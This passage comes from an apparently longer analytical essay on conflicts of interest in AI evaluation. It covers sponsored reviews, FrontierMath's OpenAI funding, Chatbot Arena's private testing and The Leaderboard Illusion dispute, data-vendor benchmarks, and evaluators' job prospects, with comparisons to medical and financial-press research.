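In October 2025 Nvidia sent Willison a preview unit of the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for running AI models with a retail price of about $4,000 (Willison 2025, *NVIDIA DGX Spark*). He had never received hardware to review before, and told readers they could consider the article his first sponsored post if they liked. Nvidia set an embargo date but paid him no cash. It did not ask for any say over the text, and he said he would have refused.

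The review praised the machine but was cautious about the software, as its subtitle, "great hardware, early days for the ecosystem", suggests. Willison later wrote in GavinAnderegg's Hacker News thread *Nvidia DGX Spark* that getting things working had become much easier since the embargo ended, because other projects had shared their integrations. His main complaint was therefore partly a result of testing early. The same could happen to any reviewer with a preview unit, and in this case it made the verdict harsher.

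In a promotional post, Nvidia put early reviews under the heading "Freaking Cool" and quoted the site HotHardware's opinion that even novices would have no trouble getting started. A company that sends out many review units can pick the most favorable sentences for its advertising, even if it leaves every reviewer free to criticize the product.

Reviewers who receive a "preview unit" should say whether they returned it, because readers can't tell from the term alone. Keeping a $4,000 computer means accepting a large gift, rather than just a loan and material for a review.

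Paid travel usually involves smaller sums. In September 2025 Microsoft showed Willison a preview of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding tool, at its offices in Seattle. Willison reported in *6 posts tagged “disclosures”* that Microsoft had covered his flight, hotel and some dinners but had not paid him for his time. He called the tool "a competent entry into the market" and noted that, unlike rival products, it did not let users paste in images. A month later he attended the GitHub Universe conference on a free ticket from Microsoft and wrote a long post about the conference's programmable badge.

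None of this reads like flattery, but a trip can influence what a writer covers as well as what the writer thinks of it. Willison might have ignored the badge if he hadn't been at the conference, and a company that can't afford to fly writers to Seattle may get no article at all. Checking only whether the praise was deserved will miss that influence.

### Sponsors and the OpenAI retreat

Sponsorship provides regular income, so it can make a writer more dependent than a single trip does. In June 2025 Willison (2025) announced that he took no sponsored content, that he would disclose any change, and that he saw his credibility as one of his most valuable assets. In February 2026 he began to sell a weekly text banner on his blog and a message at the top of his newsletter, and updated his disclosures to say so. He still takes no payment for writing about particular topics, and he gives sponsors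 no influence over his articles. He also says he has accepted no money from companies that sell language models, apart from OpenAI's fee for the GPT-5 preview.

Other writers live mostly on subscriptions. In *Disclosure Statement*, Lee, the journalist behind the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he has no outside donors or investors and that the newsletter has provided more than 90 percent of his income since the start of 2024. Subscribers may prefer some opinions to others, so this income can also influence what a writer says, but no lab can threaten to withdraw it.

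Sponsors can pay video makers for a short message inside an ordinary video or for a whole video about the sponsor's product. The second arrangement is much riskier for viewers because the video maker is then judging the sponsor's product. Companies can also offer an experience instead of a fee, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

Around the start of August, OpenAI took a group of online creators to Wildflower Farms, a luxury resort in New York's Hudson Valley. Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead*, describes private cabins, beekeeping and farm-to-table dinners. OpenAI said it wanted the guests to try its new ChatGPT Work tools, and called such events standard practice in the industry. Andrew Yeung, a commentator who was not on the trip, estimated the cost at $10,000 a head.

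OpenAI's retreat was marketing aimed at general creators and had nothing to do with benchmarking. The guests named in SAN's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and 'selling out'* were mostly creators who gave advice on careers, business or technology. OpenAI's spokesperson compared creators to traditional media "and other marketing partners." One guest, Justyn Berkovits, covers AI tools, and he told his followers that ChatGPT had flown him out.

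According to SAN, the guests' posts were broadly upbeat. This can't be attributed to the cabins, because OpenAI seems to have invited mainly people who already embraced AI. It also refused to say how many people it had invited and how many had declined.

The trip angered followers and other creators, mostly because of data centres and the ethics of taking perks from an AI company. Few published complaints were about whether the guests had described the tools accurately. Marketing-Interactive's *OpenAI's first-ever influencer brand trip sparks backlash* cites an analysis by the media-monitoring firm CARMA, which classed 59 percent of online conversations about the trip as positive and 26.1 percent as negative. These figures measure how people felt about the campaign, so they don't show whether it made the guests' advice less reliable.

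### Doctors, meals and prescriptions

Medicine has much better data, because American drug companies must report their payments to doctors and the public insurer Medicare publishes prescribing records. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues combined the two sources for 2013 in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (2016). Their data covered 279,669 physicians and 63,524 payments related to four brand-name drugs. Meals made up 95 percent of the payments and cost less than $20 on average.

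For each drug, the researchers compared physicians who had accepted a single meal promoting it with physicians who had accepted none. They measured how often each group prescribed the drug rather than alternatives of the same type, adjusting for prescribing volume, specialty, practice setting and demographics. An odds ratio above 1 means that physicians who had the meal were more likely to choose the promoted drug.

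| Promoted drug | Used for | Share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio after one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | High cholesterol | 8.8% | 1.18 |
| Nebivolol | High blood pressure | 3.3% | 1.70 |
| Olmesartan | High blood pressure | 1.6% | 1.52 |
| Desvenlafaxine | Depression | 0.6% | 2.18 |

The least popular drug, desvenlafaxine, had the largest odds ratio, 2.18. If a physician would otherwise choose it for 0.6 percent of patients, that ratio raises the share to about 1.3 percent. Prescribing rates were higher still among physicians who received more meals or more expensive ones.

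DeJong and colleagues call this an association and don't claim that meals caused the prescriptions. They are right to be cautious, because the meals took place between August and December 2013, while the prescriptions came from the whole year. Many physicians must therefore have written prescriptions before the recorded meal, and sales representatives may have preferred to feed doctors who already liked the drug.

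A newer study, *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* (2021), handles the order of events better by comparing payments in 2016 with prescriptions in 2017 among 102,590 physicians matched on their characteristics. Those who had received payments made 57.8 more insulin claims in 2017 than those who had not. But the change in claims since 2016 differed by only 2.4 between the groups, so nearly all of the gap already existed in 2016. Earlier payments may have created it, or companies may have courted heavy prescribers, and the study can't separate the two. It is also observational, so even the 2.4 extra claims may have another cause.

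Evidence on travel is similar but comes from a smaller body of work. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a 2017 review, reports that physicians who attended a drug company's symposium with all expenses paid then tripled their prescribing of two of the company's drugs. The physicians insisted that the trip had not affected them. Part of the increase may have been legitimate if the symposium taught them something useful about the drugs. The review also found no significant link between company-paid lunches or dinners and requests to add the company's drug to a hospital's approved list, so small gifts aren't always associated with favourable decisions.

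### Advertisers and recommendations

Magazine editors resemble AI reviewers more closely than doctors do, because editors publish recommendations for strangers. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, studied recommendations of mutual funds (pooled investments open to the public) from 1997 to 2002. They chose funds because investors can observe the costs and returns, making it easier to tell a good product from a favoured one.

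Money magazine put 3.0 percent of heavy advertisers' funds on its annual list of 100 funds, compared with 1.3 percent of non-advertisers' funds. Advertisers might have had better funds, so Reuter and Zitzewitz controlled for past returns, expenses, size, independent ratings and the company's total advertising elsewhere. More advertising in a magazine still went with more recommendations there, at Money, Kiplinger's Personal Finance and SmartMoney. Using a model of the Money list, they estimated that advertisers' funds that would otherwise have just missed the cut took eight or nine of the 100 places.

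They found no such effect at the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. One possible reason is that the newspapers depended less on fund advertising. Mutual funds supplied between 15 and 28 percent of the magazines' advertising revenue, but only 1.1 percent of the Times's and 3.8 percent of the Journal's. Another explanation for the Journal is that its column mostly mentioned funds because they were in the news and seldom recommended any.

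This study is correlational too, though its result is harder to explain away than those of the studies of doctors. Companies that began advertising in Money in the six months before it published its list were more likely to make the list than those that did not. Reuter and Zitzewitz think a causal effect is the most likely explanation, whether or not the editors were aware of it, but admit that they can't rule out other explanations without random variation in advertising.

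The favoured funds later performed about as well as the ones they had displaced, so the bias cost readers little. Companies had more at stake, since a positive mention in one of these magazines was associated with growth of 7 to 8 percent in the fund over the next year. Similarly, when AI models are nearly equal in quality, a reviewer who favours a friendly lab may do readers little harm while sending the lab a lot of business.

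Independence did not guarantee good advice either. Consumer Reports accepted no advertising, yet the American share funds it recommended returned 0.13 percentage points a month less than similar funds. The gap was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for risk, but the magazine's independence had not brought its readers better returns.

### How well the evidence transfers to AI evaluators

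The studies of doctors and editors concern judgments with no answer key. In AI evaluation, a reviewer's first impressions are judgments of this kind, and so to some extent are Willison's pelican drawings, although readers can look at the drawings themselves. A benchmark with fixed questions and automatic marking leaves much less room for favouritism, because a tester who has accepted dinners from a lab would have to cheat to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

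Before any marking, the tester still has to pick the tasks, write the prompt, choose the reasoning level and decide when a bad result deserves a second try. Labs sometimes help with these choices. When ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3, it followed instructions to set an additional sampling parameter alongside the usual reasoning level. A lab often knows best how to run its own model, and sampling more answers generally raises accuracy as well as cost. But the comparison becomes unfair if the tester accepts such advice from one lab and runs the others' models on default settings.

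Wine reviewing has a close parallel to rerunning a benchmark. In an earlier study that Reuter and Zitzewitz summarise, Reuter found that Wine Spectator rated its advertisers' wines slightly higher than other wines, relative to the ratings in a magazine without advertising. Wine Spectator said it tasted blind, but about half of the difference was associated with selective retasting of advertisers' wines, which blind tasting doesn't prevent. A benchmark tester with free credits from one lab can likewise rerun that lab's model after a disappointing result, and may sincerely believe that the first result was a glitch.

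The fund study also suggests that a benefit's share of the recipient's budget matters more than its dollar value. A $6,250 credit is trivial for a company with many customers but exceeds the budget of the hobbyist in the example. This is only a reasonable guess, because the newspapers and magazines also differed in other ways.

These effects may be weaker in AI than in medicine. A patient rarely sees a doctor's other prescriptions, whereas thousands of people can try a model that a blogger has praised and complain the same day. Labs also compete for attention, so a well-known evaluator who loses one lab's credits may still have another's. Neither protection helps much with a private benchmark from an unknown team, because outsiders can't rerun it and the team has few other offers.

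### Could small evaluators manage without credits?

Banning free credits would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also force many evaluators to stop. The OpenTWBench team argues that a benchmark without access to frontier models cannot show where the frontier is. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year. If evaluators had to pay the full cost themselves, readers would depend on evaluations from the labs and a few rich organisations, some of which also sell services to labs.

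Refusing credits can also distort a ranking. A hobbyist who pays for everything will tend to leave out the most expensive models, as htihle did with o1-pro, and the published ranking will favour labs with cheaper ones. This bias can arise without any contact with a lab, and it may be larger than any bias caused by a tester's gratitude for free credits.

But many useful tests cost far less than the $25,000 in the example. In a discussion of *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark*, the benchmark's creator put the total API cost of the first version at probably under $200. The invented benchmark would cost only $1,000 for all 20 models if the hobbyist cut it to 100 tasks and one run each, but the results would be less precise. For a model that gets 60 percent right, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone would rise from about 2.2 points to about 4.9. The hobbyist could still tell a strong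 model from a weak one, but could not rank the top five. According to the same discussion, a capability becomes much cheaper to use soon after it appears. A tester without credits can therefore often wait a few months for lower prices, though by then most buyers will have moved on to newer models.

Evaluators can also get money from a funder that has no model in the ranking. METR funds WeirdML, and Taiwan's computing centre funds much of OpenTWBench. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a larger grant of $600,000, specifically for computing, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026. A shared fund of credits from several labs could serve the same purpose for hobbyists, provided that no single lab chose the recipients. Without such support, small teams will often have to choose between accepting a lab's credits and running a much smaller test.

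## What happens when labs fund a benchmark or become its customers?

Credits pay for running a benchmark, but not for building and maintaining it. Labs sometimes pay for that too, either by funding the benchmark directly or by buying other services from the team behind it. The lab may then own the questions, see the answers, or become a customer the team can't afford to lose. The two best-documented cases are FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for, and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard whose operator sells evaluations to labs it ranks. Nobody has shown that payment changed a score in either case, but both disputes revealed advantages that most readers hadn't known about.

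### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI wanted mathematics problems hard enough to test the best models, and Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the organisation then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise.

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any lab's model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. Epoch asked for this permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only in time for OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December. For the first few weeks, readers could not have known that a lab had paid for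 the benchmark.

The agreement did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Many of them didn't know the details, so any who would have refused to write problems for a lab had no chance to refuse. Epoch has accepted that it should have informed the mathematicians more systematically.

On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch made its partnership with OpenAI public around the same time, but didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong complained that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the organisation should have been more open, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch then published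 its clarification.

If a lab trains a model on a benchmark's answers, the model's score becomes nearly worthless. But a lab can keep a promise not to train on the answers and still benefit from having them. It could use them to grade several versions of a model, then keep the version that did best on these particular problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but in December outsiders couldn't check.

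Epoch's remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems for checking a lab's results. OpenAI would own these problems too and see the questions, but not the solutions. If a model did far worse on them than on the rest, readers would have reason to suspect that access had helped. The check can detect only a large advantage. A model that solves about a quarter of 250 known problems would have to score about 13 percentage points lower on the 50 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the 50 holdout problems.

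Keeping the questions secret would be hard in any case. Truong and colleagues point out that anyone who tests a commercial model has to send it the full question, which the lab may log.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10 percent of the problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better software around the model, and the two tests used different selections of problems, so the lower score doesn't establish that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Still, a customer deciding whether to use o3 would have learned more from Epoch's figure, because Epoch tested the model on sale.

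Epoch has promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. This addresses most of the January complaints while still letting Epoch take money from labs. OpenAI still owns the problems it commissioned and has since paid for harder ones.

### How Chatbot Arena became a business

Chatbot Arena relies on the public to judge models. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula also used for chess. It gives each model *i* a positive strength π_i and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at π_i / (π_i + π_j). On Arena's points scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 percent of votes between them, and one with a 20-point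 lead wins about 53 percent.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started LMArena in 2023 as an open research project. Grants and donations paid for it at first, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. They and their adviser, the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica, turned it into a company in April 2025, The Next Web (2026) reports. Investors put in $100 million a month later, and in January 2026 they put in another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). The University of California's investment arm was one of the two lead investors in the January round.

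Arena, formerly LMArena, began selling a service called AI Evaluations in September 2025. Labs and other businesses pay it to find out how real users rate their models. The company's press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. Annualised sales, meaning the current pace projected over a full year, passed $30 million in December 2025. By the end of June 2026, Arena reported annualised sales of $100 million and more than 10 million monthly users. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that it raised a further $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

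Arena discloses in its *FAQ* that it supports itself by offering evaluations to businesses, labs and developers. It still has the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies under the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a bond pays for its rating. Because Arena has customers other than labs, its total sales don't show how much it would lose if a large lab left.

Arena relied on labs even before they paid it. It needs their models, and it attracts users by letting them try unreleased ones under code names. It had run more than 300 such tests by April 2025. The best-known accusation of favouritism came that month, five months before AI Evaluations went on sale, so income from that service cannot explain the practices critics described.

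### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena had given a few large labs hidden advantages. The researchers examined about 2 million battles (pairs of answers with a vote) from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. To find out who owned the anonymous models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site and recorded how the models answered questions about their identity.

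*The Leaderboard Illusion* has lead authors from Cohere, a lab that Arena ranks, and co-authors from several universities. The paper discloses this and explains that the lead authors became suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. Cohere's stake in the rankings is a good reason to check the paper's claims, and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes that easier.

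The main accusation concerned private testing, in which a lab runs unreleased variants on a leaderboard without publishing every result. In March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, Singh and colleagues found 27 anonymous Meta variants on the main Arena and 16 more on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had 10 between January and March, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. According to the later conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the 27 variants came before a single public model, which ranked second. That model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the Llama 4 that people could download.

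LMArena replied that any provider could test as many variants as its systems could handle, and that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. So LMArena didn't shut Cohere out, although at least four of those tests were experiments for the study. But Singh and colleagues learned only in late 2024, in talks with LMArena, that labs could test several variants. LMArena also promised to state this permission explicitly in its next policy, which suggests that the old one was unclear. Even a rule that applies to everyone can mainly help the labs that know about it and have many variants to test.

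Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some labs' models much more often than other labs' models. At their peaks, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34 percent of a day's battles, compared with 3.3 percent for Reka. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often so that users get good answers. This is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice gives the leading labs more data about what voters ask and like.

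The two sides also gave different figures for how much of this data went to open models. LMArena said its critics put the share at 8.8 percent, and that the true share was 40.9 percent. Much of the gap comes from how models are labeled. Singh and colleagues estimate 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and, separately, 29.7 percent for open-weight models such as Llama, whose parameters anyone can download. Together these make 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure. By the same estimates, OpenAI alone received 20.4 percent and Google 19.2 percent.

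Arena data is useful to a lab partly because users' prompts recur. In a sample from December 2024, 7.3 percent of the prompts appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples taken from Arena. An OpenAI model compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the comparisons. The last figure is 112 percent higher than the first, which is the gain the paper became known for. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the copies trained on Arena data scored slightly lower than the copy trained without it.

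LMArena correctly objected that the result isn't a gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human voters. Singh and colleagues rely on a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for one trained to do well on such prompts. Their experiment makes it likely that Arena data helps a lab climb the leaderboard, but doesn't show by how much.

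The study's last complaint, which has had less attention, is that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, while its public code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88 to 89 percent of open models and 80 percent of proprietary ones. Dropping models can distort a ranking when users' questions change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. A model that is unusually good at Russian but was dropped early would keep a score based mostly on English questions.

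### How much can a lab gain by publishing only its best score?

LMArena and its critics disagree most about how far private testing can raise a score. Suppose a lab tests 27 variants, each with a true score of 1,200 points, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. That is a realistic error for a short test of about 1,200 votes against opponents of similar strength.

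A single variant has a 2.3 percent chance of scoring more than 20 points too high. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46 percent. The highest of the 27 scores averages 2.0 standard deviations, or 20 points, above the true score. If the lab releases that variant and keeps its score, the leaderboard will show about 1,220 for a model whose true score is 1,200, even though every vote was honest.

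| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Singh and colleagues proposed a limit, such as three variants at a time, which would still leave a gain of 8 points in this example. Their proposal to publish every score would help readers more, because it would show them that the winner had outscored 26 other variants.

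The researchers also tested the simple case on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere vision model without telling LMArena they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. The margins of about 21 points either way imply a standard deviation of nearly 11, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a lab that can publish only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

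Real variants are seldom equally good, so the simple case fits the dispute less well. Suppose the variants' true levels also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best measured score is then about 45 points above the average variant, with about 36 of those points due to real differences and 9 due to luck. LMArena argues that any large boost has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help labs find their best one. LMArena is mostly right in this example, if "better" means better at winning Arena votes. A lab that tests only one variant still misses the whole 45-point gain.

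The simple case also ignores the votes Arena keeps collecting after a release. If a score that is 20 points too high is based on 1,200 votes, 2,000 new votes reduce the excess to 7.5 points, and 10,000 reduce it to about 2. LMArena itself estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as more votes arrive.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In the simple case, these gains would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than chance produces after a thousand votes. LMArena was therefore right that the size of the simulated gain depended on the spread the researchers chose.

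Even a temporary boost can be valuable, because labs advertise their rank on launch day. Under the old rules, Arena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. A launch-day score could therefore come largely from the votes that had led the lab to pick that variant.

### What Arena changed

LMArena at first promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, but only if the lab had tested more than 10 models privately at once. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, has no such threshold. Every model tested anonymously before release has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the public version.

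The 2026 policy also covers a problem like the one with Llama 4. A lab may have a model scored on Arena shortly before its general release, but it has to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Arena now keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles. Since November 2025, it has also shown the best and worst rank each model could have, given the margins of error, so readers can see when a lead of a few points means little.

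Arena has not adopted the proposal to publish every result. A lab may still test as many variants as Arena's systems can handle, receive the scores privately and withdraw a variant before its test is finished. But once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena releases the score.

Arena has weakened its commitments on sharing data. In an earlier version of the policy, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised that from July 2025 it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. In the 2026 version, Arena promises only "a fraction" of the data. It may well release more than that. But an outsider with only a sample can check the formula but can't recompute the full ranking or see whether Arena shows a paying lab's models unusually often.

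### Smaller evaluators with lab customers

Design Arena, a site where people vote on websites and other designs made by AI models, seems to depend on labs even more than Arena does. *Design Arena conflict of interest*, by the analyst firm Sacra, says the site's main paying customers are the labs it ranks. They buy private evaluations, records of user preferences, and benchmarking for launch day. Sacra puts the staff at about 10 and the company's first funding round, in August 2026, at $7.9 million. Losing one large lab would hurt a company of that size much more than it would hurt Arena.

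Design Arena's stated safeguards resemble Arena's. It pairs models at random, hides their names, documents their settings publicly and marks scores with few votes as preliminary. These measures make it hard to favour a customer in any single vote, but they don't address which variants enter the contest, which kinds of design count, or what a paying lab learns about voters' tastes that its rivals don't. Sacra thinks evaluators will do best if they keep paid work apart from the ranking, publish more of their testing software and sampling rules, and find customers other than labs.

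Artificial Analysis sells custom benchmarks and has no crowd of voters to keep its own preferences out of its index. But its questions mostly have checkable answers, and its mystery-shopper checks guard against special treatment by labs. Customer influence would be hardest to notice in the choice of tests, though the drop in Kimi K3.1 Pro's score after the October 2026 revision is not evidence of such influence.

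### Private tests by companies that sell training data

Many evaluators keep their questions secret so that labs can't train on them. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older programming puzzles from the site Codeforces but none of 10 recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older ones. But secrecy also prevents readers from checking whether the questions are fair, and this matters more when the evaluator sells to the labs it ranks.

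*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines companies that sell training data to labs and also rank the labs' models with private tests. Its main example is Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating both. Such a company has a reason to design tests that suit its clients. Even if it doesn't design them that way, the experts it hires to write training examples may also judge the models' answers. They will tend to prefer answers like their own, which a model trained on their examples will produce.

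To estimate this second effect, Bansal and Maini simulated two data companies, using GPT-4o as the experts at one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the experts at the other. Both models wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers, had both copies answer 805 new questions, and asked GPT-4o and Claude which copy was better.

GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 50.7 percent of cases, and Claude preferred its own in 60.9 percent. Claude's copy may have been a little better. If both judges favor their own copy equally, Claude's copy would have won about 55 percent of cases with an unbiased judge, and each judge shifted the result by about 6 percentage points. This was enough to turn a near tie under GPT-4o into a lead of 81 rating points under Claude.

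Neither simulated company favoured a client on purpose or leaked its test questions, so a real company could show more bias. But a single AI model has more uniform habits than a group of human experts, so human judges might show less bias. Bansal and Maini saw no such effect in Scale AI's actual rankings at the time.

They suggest that different organisations should train and evaluate models, and that evaluators should publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" listing their business ties to labs. Truong and colleagues propose a compromise on secrecy, keeping questions private but publishing what the test measures and why its scores are valid. The College Board does roughly this with the American SAT, keeping current questions confidential but publishing the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. A customer could still influence such a benchmark, but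 only within a published plan that its competitors can read.

### Sponsorship and conclusions in medical research

Medicine has the broadest evidence on whether a study's funding is associated with more favourable conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The papers compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the studies with other funding reached favourable overall conclusions, about two thirds of the sponsored ones would.

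Some of this gap may arise without bias, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work. But the usual measures of study quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, did not explain it. A trial can be rigorous by those measures and still compare a new drug with too low a dose of its rival. The written conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often than those of other studies.

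These ratios don't carry over directly to AI. A drug company typically pays for a trial of its own product, whereas FrontierMath and Arena put the same kinds of questions to many labs' models, and rivals can complain about the method. Private testing is closest to the medical problem, because a lab can withdraw a poor variant and leave little trace, just as a drug company can leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Medical journals responded to unpublished trials by requiring researchers to register each trial before it began. A leaderboard could similarly list every private test when it starts and reveal the lab's name once the model is public.

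## What follows when labs hire or invest in evaluators?

Labs also hire people who test AI models, and some invest in companies that test them. An evaluator may then be judging a future employer, a former one, or a competitor of one of its shareholders. The best evidence on how job prospects affect verdicts comes from credit rating analysts. It suggests that hoping for a job can make analysts more careful in general but too lenient toward the company that later hires them.

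### Why a benchmark works as a job application

A good benchmark shows a lab that its author can find something models do badly, turn it into tasks and write a sensible scoring rule. The lab can check this by running the benchmark on its own models and comparing the results with what it already knows about them. The same skills are useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a lab gives a model tasks and rewards the answers that score well, so somebody has to write the tasks and the scoring rules. A hobbyist's benchmark can therefore attract job offers even if the hobbyist isn't looking for a job.

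Aidan McLaughlin, whose denial about training on pelicans Willison quoted, was an informal evaluator before he joined OpenAI. While running a small AI company called Topology, he created AidanBench, a test of creativity in language models, with James Campbell and Anuja Uppuluri. At OpenAI he has helped to train several versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) presents him as a researcher at the company.

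This doesn't establish that OpenAI hired him because of AidanBench, or that he wrote it with a job in mind. He had other relevant experience, including two years of benchmarking and design work for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. He and his co-authors also published AidanBench's code, so others can run the test without him.

A benchmark with secret questions is harder to trust once its author joins a lab, because the lab then employs someone who knows the questions and outsiders can't check whether that person has kept them secret. Even a scrupulous author may steer the lab's training toward the skills the benchmark measures, because the author thinks those skills are important.

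### Job prospects, past jobs and shares

The prospect of a job at a lab gives an evaluator a reason to please the lab before it decides whether to hire them. Readers will seldom know about this prospect, which may begin as a vague hope that the evaluator hasn't mentioned to anyone, even the lab.

Even a small chance of a job at a lab can be worth more than free credits. Suppose a hobbyist would earn $1 million more over several years at a lab than elsewhere, and a harsh review would cut the chance of an offer from 5 percent to 3 percent. The review would cost the hobbyist $20,000 on average, about three times the $6,250 in credits in the earlier example. If the lab prefers candid testers, the same review might instead raise the chance to 7 percent and gain the hobbyist $20,000 on average. The size of the incentive is fairly easy to estimate, but whether it favors harsh or gentle reviews depends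 on what the lab wants from the people it hires.

Shares differ from job prospects because their owner gains whenever the lab does well, whatever the lab thinks of the owner. For most informal evaluators, the sums at stake in any one review are tiny. A blogger with $200,000 of a lab's shares would lose $20 if a bad review lowered the lab's value by 0.01 percent. An evaluator with the same holding whose review lowered it by 5 percent would lose $10,000. So shares matter most when investors act on the review, whereas a job prospect can matter even to a blogger with very few readers if one of them hires for a lab. But people don't usually calculate this before they write, and someone who has put their savings into a company may think well of it for other reasons.

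A lab has much less leverage over evaluators who used to work there, unless they still own shares or want to return. They may keep friends and habits from the lab, or a grudge against it, so they could be biased for or against it. They also bring knowledge that an outsider would take years to acquire.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives two examples from professional evaluation. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor in its safety document for the GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a report for the evaluator Transluce that assessed GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. Neither case is evidence that a finding was wrong. Bak-Coleman is a severe critic of these organisations, and his main objection is that they ask too little about recent work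 when they check for conflicts. The scientific journal PNAS treats an author's competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

### Rating analysts who join the companies they rated

Credit rating analysts judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and many later work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined whether these analysts rated their future employers too generously before changing jobs.

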